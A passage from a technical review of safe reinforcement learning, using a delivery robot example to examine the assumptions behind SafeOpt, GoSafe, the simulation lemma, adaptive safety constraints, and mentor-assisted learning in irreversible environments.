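3. It tries settings anywhere in the range, including ones that may be unsafe, and monitors the state throughout. If the state reaches the border of the region from which recovery is known to work, it switches to a backup setting that is safe there.

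If a trial in the third stage ends without an intervention, the algorithm treats the new setting as safe and restarts the search from there. If the algorithm intervenes, it records the failure, but it may retry the setting later once it can recover from more states.

For the delivery robot, this means accelerating to 14 km/h while monitoring the shaking, and dropping back to 9 km/h before the shaking gets too strong to stop. The robot has to pass through 12 and 13 km/h first. If it shakes past the border at those speeds every time, GoSafe will intervene every time and never learn that 14 km/h is fine. Likewise, under the theorem, GoSafe finds the best setting overall only if the robot, using that setting, stays within the states from which the algorithm can learn to recover.

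Baumann, Marco and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that has to balance on a rotating arm. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it began. After 20 rounds of the first stage and 100 of the second, GoSafe found another safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A competing method that tolerates failures found a similar controller within 28 rounds, but dropped the pole 10 times in one run and 7 in another. GoSafe used a fixed multiplier of 3 in these experiments, so the results are evidence that the approach works but don't confirm the theorem.

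GoSafe suits a pendulum better than a delivery robot on a street because it assumes that the starting state and the controller's settings completely determine what happens next. A cyclist who swerves breaks that assumption. GoSafe also needs a backup controller that works within moments. An owner who only wants the robot to avoid harm can leave this premise unchecked and accept slower deliveries.

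### 6. The measured cost captures the harm

The robot's cost is the number of seconds it spends moving within half a metre of a person, regardless of speed. This averages 11 seconds per delivery at 6 km/h and 18.4 at 11 km/h, an increase of about two-thirds. But impact energy grows with the square of speed, so it is 3.4 times as high at 11 km/h. If the risk of injury per second of closeness is proportional to that energy, the total risk is 5.6 times as high at the faster speed, even though both speeds are within the limit.

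The engineers can fix this by weighting each second by the square of the speed. They can also add separate safety constraints, for example on hard stops and time spent blocking the pavement, because Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt allows any number of them.

Continuity guarantees can't limit a harm that nobody thought to record. If a delivery robot's cost function counts only people who come within half a metre of it, it may miss a cyclist who swerves into traffic to avoid the robot. More test deliveries would make the estimate of that cost more precise, but they wouldn't reveal the missing harm. To find this kind of error, the engineers need information from outside the robot, such as complaints and hospital records.

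### 7. The distance reflects what matters

L limits how much the cost can change per unit of distance between two settings, so its meaning depends on how that distance is defined. Suppose the engineers describe each setting by air temperature as well as top speed, and count 1 °C as much as 1 km/h. Going from 2 °C to −1 °C is then a distance of 3, the same as going from 8 to 11 km/h. L = 2 would limit the rise in cost to 6 seconds, but the road may freeze as the temperature drops, and the cost could then rise by more.

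Leaving out a variable is worse, because no value of L can correct for it. Suppose the engineers describe each delivery only by speed, load and temperature, and one route passes a school. Two deliveries that match in all three have a distance of zero, so the inequality requires their expected costs to be equal. But their expected costs differ if only one of them passes the school. Averaging over routes solves this as long as the mix of routes stays the same.

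Choosing variables closer to the cause of the harm makes the premise more plausible. Tyre grip, for example, affects braking much more directly than temperature does. Two roads with the same grip are similar for braking, even if one is wet and the other dusty, and stopping distance changes gradually with grip as long as there is some grip. However, the robot then has to measure grip, which is harder than measuring temperature.

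#### The number of tests

Adding every variable that might matter requires many more tests, and the number grows as quickly as it did for the robot's settings. Suppose each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is again the largest difference in any one variable, L is 1, and every test result is 0.1 below the limit. Each test then covers a fifth of each variable's range, so two variables take 25 tests and ten variables take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

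If each test takes 100 deliveries, 25 tests use a quarter of the robot's working life, and 9,765,625 tests would use the working lives of nearly 100,000 robots. Using ordinary straight-line distance would require even more tests. A ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has a volume of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so covering the cube would take at least 3.9 billion tests.

SafeOpt also becomes difficult to compute with more variables because it normally checks a grid of candidate settings, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as impractical beyond about three variables. They propose a variant that searches the region around each past test without a grid. Tokmak and colleagues use finer grids in small regions, which helped on simulated robots with six and eight variables, where SafeOpt hardly explored. Both changes reduce the computation, but neither extends the range of settings that a single test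 can certify as safe.

The calculation is too pessimistic for settings that the engineers control, because they can search for a good setting without covering the whole cube. Every corner is only 0.5 from the centre by the same measure of distance. If each test again shows a margin of 0.1, engineers who know which direction to go in can reach any corner in five steps, even with ten variables.

The robot can't choose the weather, crowds and road surfaces it meets. It has to be safe in every combination that occurs, so the engineers need to cover them all. They can leave out variables that don't affect safety, and if only two of the ten matter, 25 tests are enough. But then they are making another assumption, that the other eight don't matter, and checking it takes tests in which those eight vary.

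### Which failures would show

| Premise | What data can do | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Reveal a jump once there are tests on both sides of it | A certified setting may be unsafe |
| Known L | Show that L is too small, never that it is large enough | A certified setting may be unsafe |
| Valid intervals | Refute a norm bound or noise model, never confirm it | An unsafe setting may look safe after testing |
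| Safe seed | Check it directly | Harm may start with the first delivery |
| Connected settings | Find other safe regions if the robot has a reliable backup | The robot earns less, and nobody notices |
| Right cost | Nothing, without outside records of harm | Harm continues while the measured cost stays low |
| Right distance | Expose a missing variable if similar settings give different results | Safety fails in conditions that the engineers thought they had covered |

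Errors in L and unexpected jumps usually show up quickly when the cost occurs often. If the true cost at 11 km/h is 26 seconds, the first batch of 100 deliveries will average close to 26, and the engineers can then slow the robot down. This limits the extra risk to people on the street to those 100 deliveries.

When the harm is rare, the same errors can stay hidden. If a wrong L leads the engineers to certify a setting at one fatal crash per million deliveries when the true rate is one per 100,000, the robot still has about a 90% chance of finishing all 10,000 deliveries without a fatal crash. The engineers would probably take a clean record as evidence that they had been right.

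## When the environment or the task changes

The certificates in the previous sections all apply to one robot in one town. If the owner sends the robot to a second town, or winter comes, its settings stay the same but its environment changes. The engineers' test results carry over only if similar environments lead to similar harm. The length of the run also matters, because the effects of a small difference between two environments can build up from one step to the next.

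### The simulation lemma

The standard result about two similar environments is the simulation lemma, which researchers often use to compare a simulator with reality. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 paper on exploration.

Suppose the same policy runs for H steps in each of two towns, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the step costs in the two towns differ by at most ε_g and the next-state distributions differ by at most ε_P in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the two towns in the probability of any set of next states.

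Let D_t be the largest possible gap between the towns in expected cost from step t to the end, starting from the same state. Three things contribute to it:

1. The cost of step t itself differs by at most ε_g.
2. The towns may send the robot to different next states. This affects at most ε_P of the probability, and the H − t remaining steps can cost at most H − t, so it adds at most ε_P · (H − t).
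3. From the same next state onwards, the expected costs differ by at most D_{t+1}.

So D_t ≤ ε_g + ε_P · (H − t) + D_{t+1}. Adding this up over all the steps gives

D_1 ≤ H · ε_g + (H(H − 1)/2) · ε_P.

Errors from the step cost grow in proportion to the length of the run, but errors from the transitions grow with its square, because a wrong transition at the start can affect every later step.

For long runs the bound exceeds the largest possible cost. Lobel and Parr explain that the argument allows the two towns to misplace a fresh ε_P of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the towns still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_P of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_P)^t of it is left. With equal step costs, the gap in expected cost is then at most

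H − (1 − (1 − ε_P)^H)/ε_P.

The table compares the two bounds for ε_g = 0 and ε_P = 0.001:

| Run | Largest possible cost | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 1,800 steps, one delivery | 1,800 | 1,619 | 965 |
| 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |
| 100 episodes of 100 steps | 10,000 | 495 | 479 |

Even the better bound is nearly vacuous at 10,000 steps, and a better proof can't tighten it. Suppose that in the second town, grit jams the robot's distance sensor with a chance of 0.001 per second, and that a robot with a jammed sensor drives too close to people every second until the end of the run. The first town has no grit, and the cost there is zero. The expected cost in the second town is then exactly the figure in the last column. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of worlds, in which the agent can slip into a state it never leaves,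 to show that their bound is tight for discounted rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that better guarantees will have to come from changing how simulators are trained, not from tighter analysis of the gap.

For a catastrophe, the error in the probability grows only linearly with the number of steps, because a catastrophe can happen only once. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the lemma into two parts, and the first compares the probabilities of whole histories in the two worlds. Over T steps, these probabilities can differ by at most T · ε_P, and so can the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. If tests in the first town put the robot's lifetime risk at 0.5% and the council accepts 1%, the risk can rise by at most 0.005. Over 18 million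 steps, ε_P can therefore be at most 0.005 divided by 18 million, or about 3 in 10 billion.

### What resets and forgetting contribute

Splitting 10,000 steps into 100 episodes cuts the bound from 9,000 to 479, because each reset returns the robot to the same start in both towns, and the difference between the towns has to build up again from zero. In the example, resetting means that a mechanic cleans the sensor after every episode.

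If nobody cleans the sensor at the depot, the robot's whole service life is one run of 18 million steps, even if the engineers call each delivery an episode. Suppose the grit is much rarer and jams the sensor only once in a million seconds. Over the robot's life, the second town then adds about 16,000 seconds of driving too close to people if someone cleans the sensor after every delivery, and about 17 million seconds if nobody ever cleans it.

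A world that quickly forgets the past can do the same job as a reset. Let C be the most that the next state can change the expected cost of everything after it. In step 2 of the derivation, C then replaces H − t, and the bound becomes

H · (ε_g + C · ε_P),

which grows only in proportion to H. If vibration shakes the grit loose with a 10% chance each second, a jam lasts ten seconds on average, so C is 10. Over 10,000 steps, with a jam rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 100 seconds. That is less than with a mechanic every 100 steps.

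*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for deterministic worlds, with forgetting as an explicit condition. Each step multiplies a small difference in state by a growth factor of at most L_f · (1 + L_π), where L_f describes the world and L_π describes how sharply the policy reacts. The bound requires γ · L_f · (1 + L_π) < 1, where γ is the discount factor. If the growth factor is 0.9, an error of 1 cm per step never adds up to more than 10 cm. But discounting can satisfy the condition even when differences grow. With γ = 0.99 and a growth factor of 1.005, the product is just below 1, although a difference of 1 mm could grow to 8 m in one half-hour delivery. The discounted total gives almost no weight to an error in the twenty-ninth minute, even though it could injure a pedestrian.

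### Measuring the difference between two worlds

To use the lemma, the engineers need a value for ε_P. Tests in the first town showed that the robot spends at most 14 seconds per delivery too close to people, and the limit is 20. With 1,800 steps, the six-second margin allows an ε_P of at most 3.7 in a million. Suppose the only possible difference between the towns is one new kind of event in one particular state. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the event's probability is within that bound, the engineers would need about 800,000 visits to that state without the event occurring. A batch of 100 deliveries in the second town would directly measure the time spent too close to people, so for frequent harm, testing there with an attendant is better than relying on the lemma.

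*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a less demanding version of the lemma, in which the transition error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the two worlds. Suppose the towns differ only at level crossings, by 0.1, and the robot spends one second in 10,000 at a crossing. The worst-case bound is then close to the maximum of 1,800 seconds per delivery. If the crossings are spread evenly through the delivery, the average difference is 0.00001 and the bound based on it is about 16 seconds.

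Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If the robot always stops after exactly 2.00 m in one town and exactly 2.01 m in the other, it never reaches the same state in both, so the total variation is 1, its maximum, even though the difference is harmless. Versions of the lemma based on distance, such as the one in *On Training in Imagination*, would count the difference as 1 cm. But they need the world, the policy and the reward or cost to be Lipschitz continuous, so the doubts about jumps and unknown constants apply to them as well.

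### When conditions shift during service

The world can also change around a robot that is already at work. Researchers often describe the conditions by a context κ, a list of numbers for things like traffic density and sensor noise. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound on the chance of an unsafe state after the context has moved by a distance δ:

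P(violation) ≤ α + L · δ.

Here α is the chance of a violation in the old context, with the policy learned there, and L is the sensitivity to changes in context. This is the same continuity step as before, with context in place of top speed. The owner could use it to decide when to test again. If α is 1%, L is half a percentage point per unit, and the owner accepts a 2% chance of a violation, the context can change by two units before the risk reaches that limit. If the context drifts by half a unit a month, the old test results stay valid for four months.

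The paper only sketches a proof, in which a bounded shift in context changes the transition probabilities by a bounded amount, and this limits the change in the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The sketch doesn't account for how long the agent has been running under the new conditions. If the shift changes each step's transition probabilities by 0.001, the overlap argument allows the chance of being in an unsafe state to rise by up to 10 percentage points after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. A single L can therefore hold over a fixed short period, or for a system whose current state soon stops depending on its earlier ones, but a long run may need a much larger L.

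The method built around this bound doesn't use L. It asks whether the agent can adapt in time:

1. A neural network estimates the current context from recent steps, and another forecasts the context ten updates ahead.
2. The distance between the two is the adaptation that the agent will need.
3. The program compares this distance with a threshold taken from training. The threshold is a quantile of the shifts after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a tolerated level.
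4. If the needed adaptation is above the threshold, a shield accepts only actions with a lower estimated risk than usual. The agent can also receive a penalty on risky actions while it learns.

A weakness of the threshold is that it comes only from shifts the agent recovered from. If the agent recovered from ten shifts of size 3 but not from ninety others of the same size, the threshold could still be 3.

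Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while the traffic switches between regimes. At every step there was a 50% chance of a switch. Each version trained for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The figures are shares of steps with a violation:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
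| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combination did best just after a switch, but its 95% confidence interval there overlaps with that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. Tomashevskiy concludes that the combination helps mainly in the short term after a change.

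The experiment probably does not measure recovery from a change. Switches occur every other step on average, so the 1,000 steps after any switch contain about 500 more, as the paper partly acknowledges. The unprotected agent had the same violation rate soon after a switch as long after it, so there is no sign that switches cause a temporary rise in danger. The experiment shows that the protected versions had fewer violations in constantly changing traffic. They may also have earned less reward, since the paper does not fully analyze how well the car did its task. The method also had fewer violations than the unprotected agent in further runs with rarer switches, but the size of the difference varied. Even at the lowest switching rate, a 1,000-step window would contain about ten switches.

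### Constraints that change with the conditions

A fixed rule can become outdated when conditions change. A following distance that is safe on a dry road may be too short on a wet one, even though the goal is still to avoid collisions. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes LILAC+, a safety layer that keeps the goal and adjusts the rule. It allows an action only if the action meets three limits. The first sets gaps and closing speeds according to current and forecast traffic. The second tightens those values when conditions seem to change faster than the agent can adapt. The third turns the remaining safety budget into a limit on the next step, much like the budget formula described earlier.

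The test was again a simulated motorway merge. Under the strongest changes in conditions, the results over 30 runs were:

| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints already removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward. Stricter fixed constraints might have done the same, but Tomashevskiy reports no such comparison. LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance from other vehicles than the fixed constraints did and still had fewer violations, which suggests that it wasn't just more cautious everywhere. Versions with only some of its three limits had more violations than the full version.

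The safety argument depends on five conditions:

- The estimates and forecasts of the context are accurate enough.
- The three limits correctly express what is safe in each context.
- The division of the safety budget into step limits is valid.
- At least one allowed action, or a workable fallback, always exists.
- Conditions don't change too much within the forecast period.

If these conditions hold, every action the agent takes meets the limits. This follows almost directly from the design, because the program blocks all other actions. Nearly all the difficulty is in making sure the conditions hold.

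The experiment hardly tested the first condition, because the program read the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator. Even in test conditions that training had not included, the car never had to work out that something had changed. A delivery robot would have to infer ice from the way its wheels slip. LILAC+ predicts the next context by counting past changes from one context to another, so the robot's forecasts would be weakest on the first icy morning, when it needed them most but had no past changes to ice to count.

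### When the task is new

Many agents receive their task only after deployment. The delivery robot gets a new address with every parcel, and its owner may later ask it to carry hot soup or work inside a hospital. Its engineers can train it on some tasks and hope that it handles the others safely. This is reasonable if the right way to drive changes gradually from one task to the next.

Here the continuity constant L limits how fast the correct behaviour changes with the task, whereas in SafeOpt it limits how fast the cost changes when the engineers change a setting. If the correct behaviour changes slowly, a learner can fill in the gaps between the tasks it has seen.

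Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour changes faster with the task than behaviour that ignores safety. A robot driving to a destination shows why this is plausible. If it may drive anywhere, moving the destination ten metres to the left shifts its path a little to the left. But if it has to avoid a school yard on the way, the same small move can switch the best route from one side of the yard to the other.

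#### The theorem

Their theorem covers a simpler case without obstacles, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets how heavily each kind of deviation counts against the reward. For the delivery robot, Q might say whether keeping to the middle of the pavement matters more than keeping a steady speed. For each Q there is a best controller, a matrix K that turns the state into an action. Without safety requirements, K_unsafe(Q) maximises the expected reward under random disturbances. With them, K_safe(Q) maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Write Lip(K) for the Lipschitz constant of this mapping from tasks to controllers. Then

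Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), where c = a³ / ( ‖A‖ · (2 + 4 · ‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖) ).

‖A‖ measures how much of the current state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions are penalized. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the direction in which the state decays most slowly is also the one in which actions have the strongest effect and the smallest penalty.

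The theorem is informative only if c is above 1. In one set of simulations, Slutzky and colleagues used ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and a = 0.9, which makes c equal to 0.243/‖A‖. With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe mapping is at least 4.9 times as steep as the ordinary one. With ‖A‖ = 0.35, c is 0.69, and the theorem doesn't show which mapping is steeper. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that settle quickly without control. An ordinary controller has little to do in such a system, so it hardly varies with the task, and even a moderately steep safe mapping is steep by comparison.

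The proof also assumes that the system is stable by a certain margin and that its matrices are symmetric and commute, conditions that few real machines satisfy. In simulations, the estimated ratio was consistently above 1 even when these assumptions failed or c was below 1. The slope estimated for each mapping is the steepest between any two of several thousand sampled tasks, so it can miss a steeper slope elsewhere.

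#### The experiments

A steeper mapping need not be harder to learn. Doubling every controller doubles the Lipschitz constant, for example, and leaves the shape of the mapping as it was. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also trained students to imitate a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and measured how far each student's actions were from its teacher's. The error in this table is the squared difference as a share of the squared size of the teacher's action:

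| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |

The simulated quadcopter had two seconds to fly towards a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had trained against pushes of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then had to fly to 10 new ones. The error is measured relative to the size of the action, so larger actions alone can't explain the gap.

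The third setting was office software for managing customer records. The student was a language model with about a billion parameters, and the teacher was the larger GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. The rules included telling the user before saving personal data and warning about invalid email addresses. When the teacher had the rules, the student's error was 16.5 on the kinds of task it had trained on and 25.9 on new ones. When the teacher didn't have them, the student's error was 15.8 and 16.9. The experiment used only 30 kinds of task and one small student, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

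Slutzky and colleagues say both teachers are similarly easy to imitate on trained tasks, which is true of the table above but not of every experiment. In a 20-dimensional linear system where the student copied the controller matrix directly, its error on the trained tasks was 1.9% with the safe teacher and 0.5% with the other. This worse fit to the trained tasks may account for part of the gap on new tasks in that experiment.

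A more important limit is that these errors don't measure accidents. Slutzky and colleagues compare actions because comparing rewards would be misleading when safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn. Because the errors are squared, the quadcopter's 1.4% means that its actions typically differed from its teacher's by about 12%. A quadcopter with that error may still avoid every forbidden cube, even if another with a smaller error hits one. The experiments show that safe behaviour was harder to copy to new tasks, but not how much more often the students did harm.

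The results also cover only imitation, and an agent that learns from its own costs could behave differently. The theorem deals with disturbances but not forbidden zones.

The delivery robot's success at new tasks is poor evidence that it is safe at them. If its engineers see it find new addresses without trouble and base L on that, they may set L too low for safety. The difference matters more as tasks get more varied. If three numbers describe a task and safe behaviour changes ten times as fast, keeping the same worst-case error takes a thousand times as many training tasks.

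Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to describe tasks so that safe behaviour changes more gradually as the description changes. For deliveries, describing the crowds and crossings along the route would probably work better than giving the street address, because quiet streets in different towns would then have similar descriptions.

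## Deployments without resets, where some errors are permanent

A delivery robot that handles a new task badly can often try again, but not if it falls down a stairwell. Most of the learning guarantees so far rely on a reset after every episode. Without resets, the robot has only one run and must stay safe throughout, including while it is still learning.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. The delivery robot would face this problem in an unfamiliar building with two identical doors, one leading to a depot where it would always have work and the other to a stairwell that would wreck it.

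No learning rule does well in both versions of this building. If a rule picks the left door with probability q, the robot ends up in the stairwell with probability 1 − q when the depot is on the left, and with probability q when it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so under any rule, the robot loses at least half of its lifetime reward in expectation in one of the two versions. Staying outside doesn't help, because then the robot never reaches the depot. If the robot were reset after each episode, it could try both doors and lose one episode out of 10,000.

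Some theories avoid the problem of permanent errors by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state, not from the start. By that measure, a wrecked robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing afterwards. The agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, meaning its behaviour becomes as good as possible in the long run.

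*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. It also notes that a Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs the likely harm of each experiment against its likely benefit, may stop exploring. That agent has a better chance of surviving but may never find the treasure.

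*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested standard, reset-free and safe-learning methods in environments with a trap of adjustable strength. As the trap became harder to escape, every reset-free and safe-learning method got stuck in it, while methods with resets kept learning. Some of the methods learn a second policy that brings the agent back after a mistake. This worked when mistakes were easy to reverse, but no policy could bring the agent back once the trap pulled harder than the agent's motors could push.

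### Why a small average isn't enough

The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, such as the √T growth described earlier. Suppose each fatal crash adds 1 to the robot's regret. Over its 18 million seconds of service, a regret of √T would allow about 4,200 fatal crashes. That is one crash about every 70 minutes of driving, and the average rate would keep falling if the robot stayed in service longer.

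Plaut and colleagues instead want the total itself to approach zero for longer planned deployments, and they call this subconstant regret. They reach this goal by letting the agent ask a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over a vehicle. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t, which describes its situation in n numbers. It then either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is again the chance of surviving the whole deployment. Writing π^m for the mentor's policy, the regret is

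R_T = μ_1(x_1, π^m(x_1)) · … · μ_T(x_T, π^m(x_T)) − μ_1(x_1, y_1) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T).

If the robot has a 99.5% chance of surviving its service life under the mentor's choices and a 99.2% chance under its own, the regret is 0.003. The agent should also need less help over time, so the share of steps on which it asks for help has to go to zero as T grows.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. With a mentor, the door problem is easy, because the robot asks once and goes through the right door.

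### Local generalization

A robot that can ask for help still has to decide when to ask. It will hardly ever see exactly the same situation twice, so it needs some way to apply an old answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which says that for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs are for acting in situation x. The first is for the action the mentor would take in x, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in the similar situation x′.

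For example, suppose a robot wants to cross a road, and x is the gap in traffic in seconds. The mentor crosses only if the gap is at least 6 seconds. The robot once asked at a gap of 6.0 seconds, and the mentor crossed. The gap is now 5.8 seconds, so the mentor would wait. If L is 0.001 per second, a one-second change in the gap changes the chance that crossing causes a catastrophe by at most 0.001. Crossing now would be a mistake, but it would add at most 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to the chance of catastrophe compared with crossing at 6.0 seconds.

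The local generalization assumption follows from ordinary Lipschitz continuity if the mentor always picks the safest action. If the safety of every action changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the mentor's action at x′ is at most K · ‖x − x′‖ less safe when the robot takes it at x. The highest safety available at x also exceeds the highest available at x′ by at most K · ‖x − x′‖. Adding the two bounds gives L = 2K.

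Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the robot would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general without asking the mentor too often, even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

### When asking is not enough

Local generalization and a mentor don't guarantee safety either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, there is an environment where the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does.

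In one such world, the inputs from 0 to 1 are split into f equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other action is also perfectly safe at the edges, but its payoff dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because the two actions are equally safe at each edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

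Suppose T is 1,000,000, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of being fatal, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or less than 1 in 70,000.

The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps. With only a few hundred sections, the agent could cover them all with 1,000 questions. With a million, the wrong action would carry an average risk of only 1/4,000,000 per step, and even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of about 78%. A suitable number of sections always exists if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

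The mentor in this world follows a rule that switches back and forth thousands of times in no pattern an agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "cross if the gap is at least c seconds" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule crosses at a short gap and waits at a longer one.

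In standard online learning, a finite VC dimension isn't enough if an adversary picks the inputs. With the rules for crossing, the adversary can keep forcing mistakes by choosing gaps where either answer is still possible. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent with a mentor can cope with such an adversary for some classes of policies, but they leave open whether it always can. Their theorem therefore also requires either smooth inputs or a class with finite Littlestone dimension. Inputs are smooth if no narrow range of them is much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution. A finite Littlestone dimension limits the number of mistakes that even an adversary can force on a good learner. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for traffic, since nobody chooses gaps to confuse the robot.

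### The algorithm and its rates

The algorithm mostly follows a learned policy and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. It gives a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. At each step, it does the following:

1. With probability p, it asks the mentor as a check and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with the chance of each in proportion to its weight.
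3. It finds the nearest stored input at which the mentor chose the same action that the picked policy now proposes. If that input is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If the input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The checks keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule keeps the harm from each one small. If the robot proposes to cross at a gap of 5.8 seconds, it looks only for earlier gaps at which the mentor crossed. It ignores a closer stored case, in which the mentor waited at 5.7 seconds, because that case isn't evidence that crossing is safe.

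Both parts depend on a single parameter ε. The number of mistakes is about T · ε, the set distance is ε^(1/n), and p is 1/√(εT). Choosing ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) gives a regret of about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. With T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
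| Steps with a wrong action | 100 | 1.9 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions to the mentor | 100,000 | 720,000 |

In one dimension, 100 mistakes with a loss of at most 0.0001 each add up to a loss of at most 0.01. In ten dimensions, covering the space would take too many questions, so the algorithm can't keep the distance small. A single mistake may then cause a loss of 0.27, so the algorithm has to avoid nearly all mistakes, which it does by checking at 72% of steps.

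The total risk can fall as the planned deployment gets longer, because the agent applies a smaller distance limit from the first step. In one dimension, an agent asks beyond a distance of 0.01 if its planned deployment is 1,000 steps, and beyond 0.0001 if it is 1,000,000 steps.

Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't need L as an input. But its regret is proportional to L, so an owner who doesn't know L can't tell how safe the robot is.

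### Agents that also seek reward

The survival model leaves out reward and compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs. If the robot takes a wrong turn into a dangerous street, the model compares it only with how well the mentor would do in that street, although the mentor would never have gone there. Plaut and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an agent can earn high reward in an irreversible environment without a reset while needing less and less help.

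*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can. Here the mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and the regret is the difference in their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Local generalization now applies to transitions, so the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states.

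The proof splits the regret into the reward the agent loses by choosing different actions from the mentor in the states it reaches, and the reward it loses by reaching worse states. For the second part, the proof uses the fact that the agent never sees the payoffs, so the survival guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one where the catastrophe is drifting away from the mentor's likely states. If R bounds the summed extra risk of any such catastrophe, the reward regret is at most (T + 1) · R.

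An algorithm that is safe for every definition of catastrophe being considered has to behave much like the mentor, which is why the agent earns reward. Safety in one environment would not be enough to ensure reward, because a robot that stays parked never crashes but also delivers nothing.

The new version also asks fewer questions. At 1,000,000 steps, it has asked about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. Its survival regret is slightly higher, at about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten. Its reward regret has the same order as the number of questions, so in ten dimensions the agent could lose more than half of the largest possible reward.

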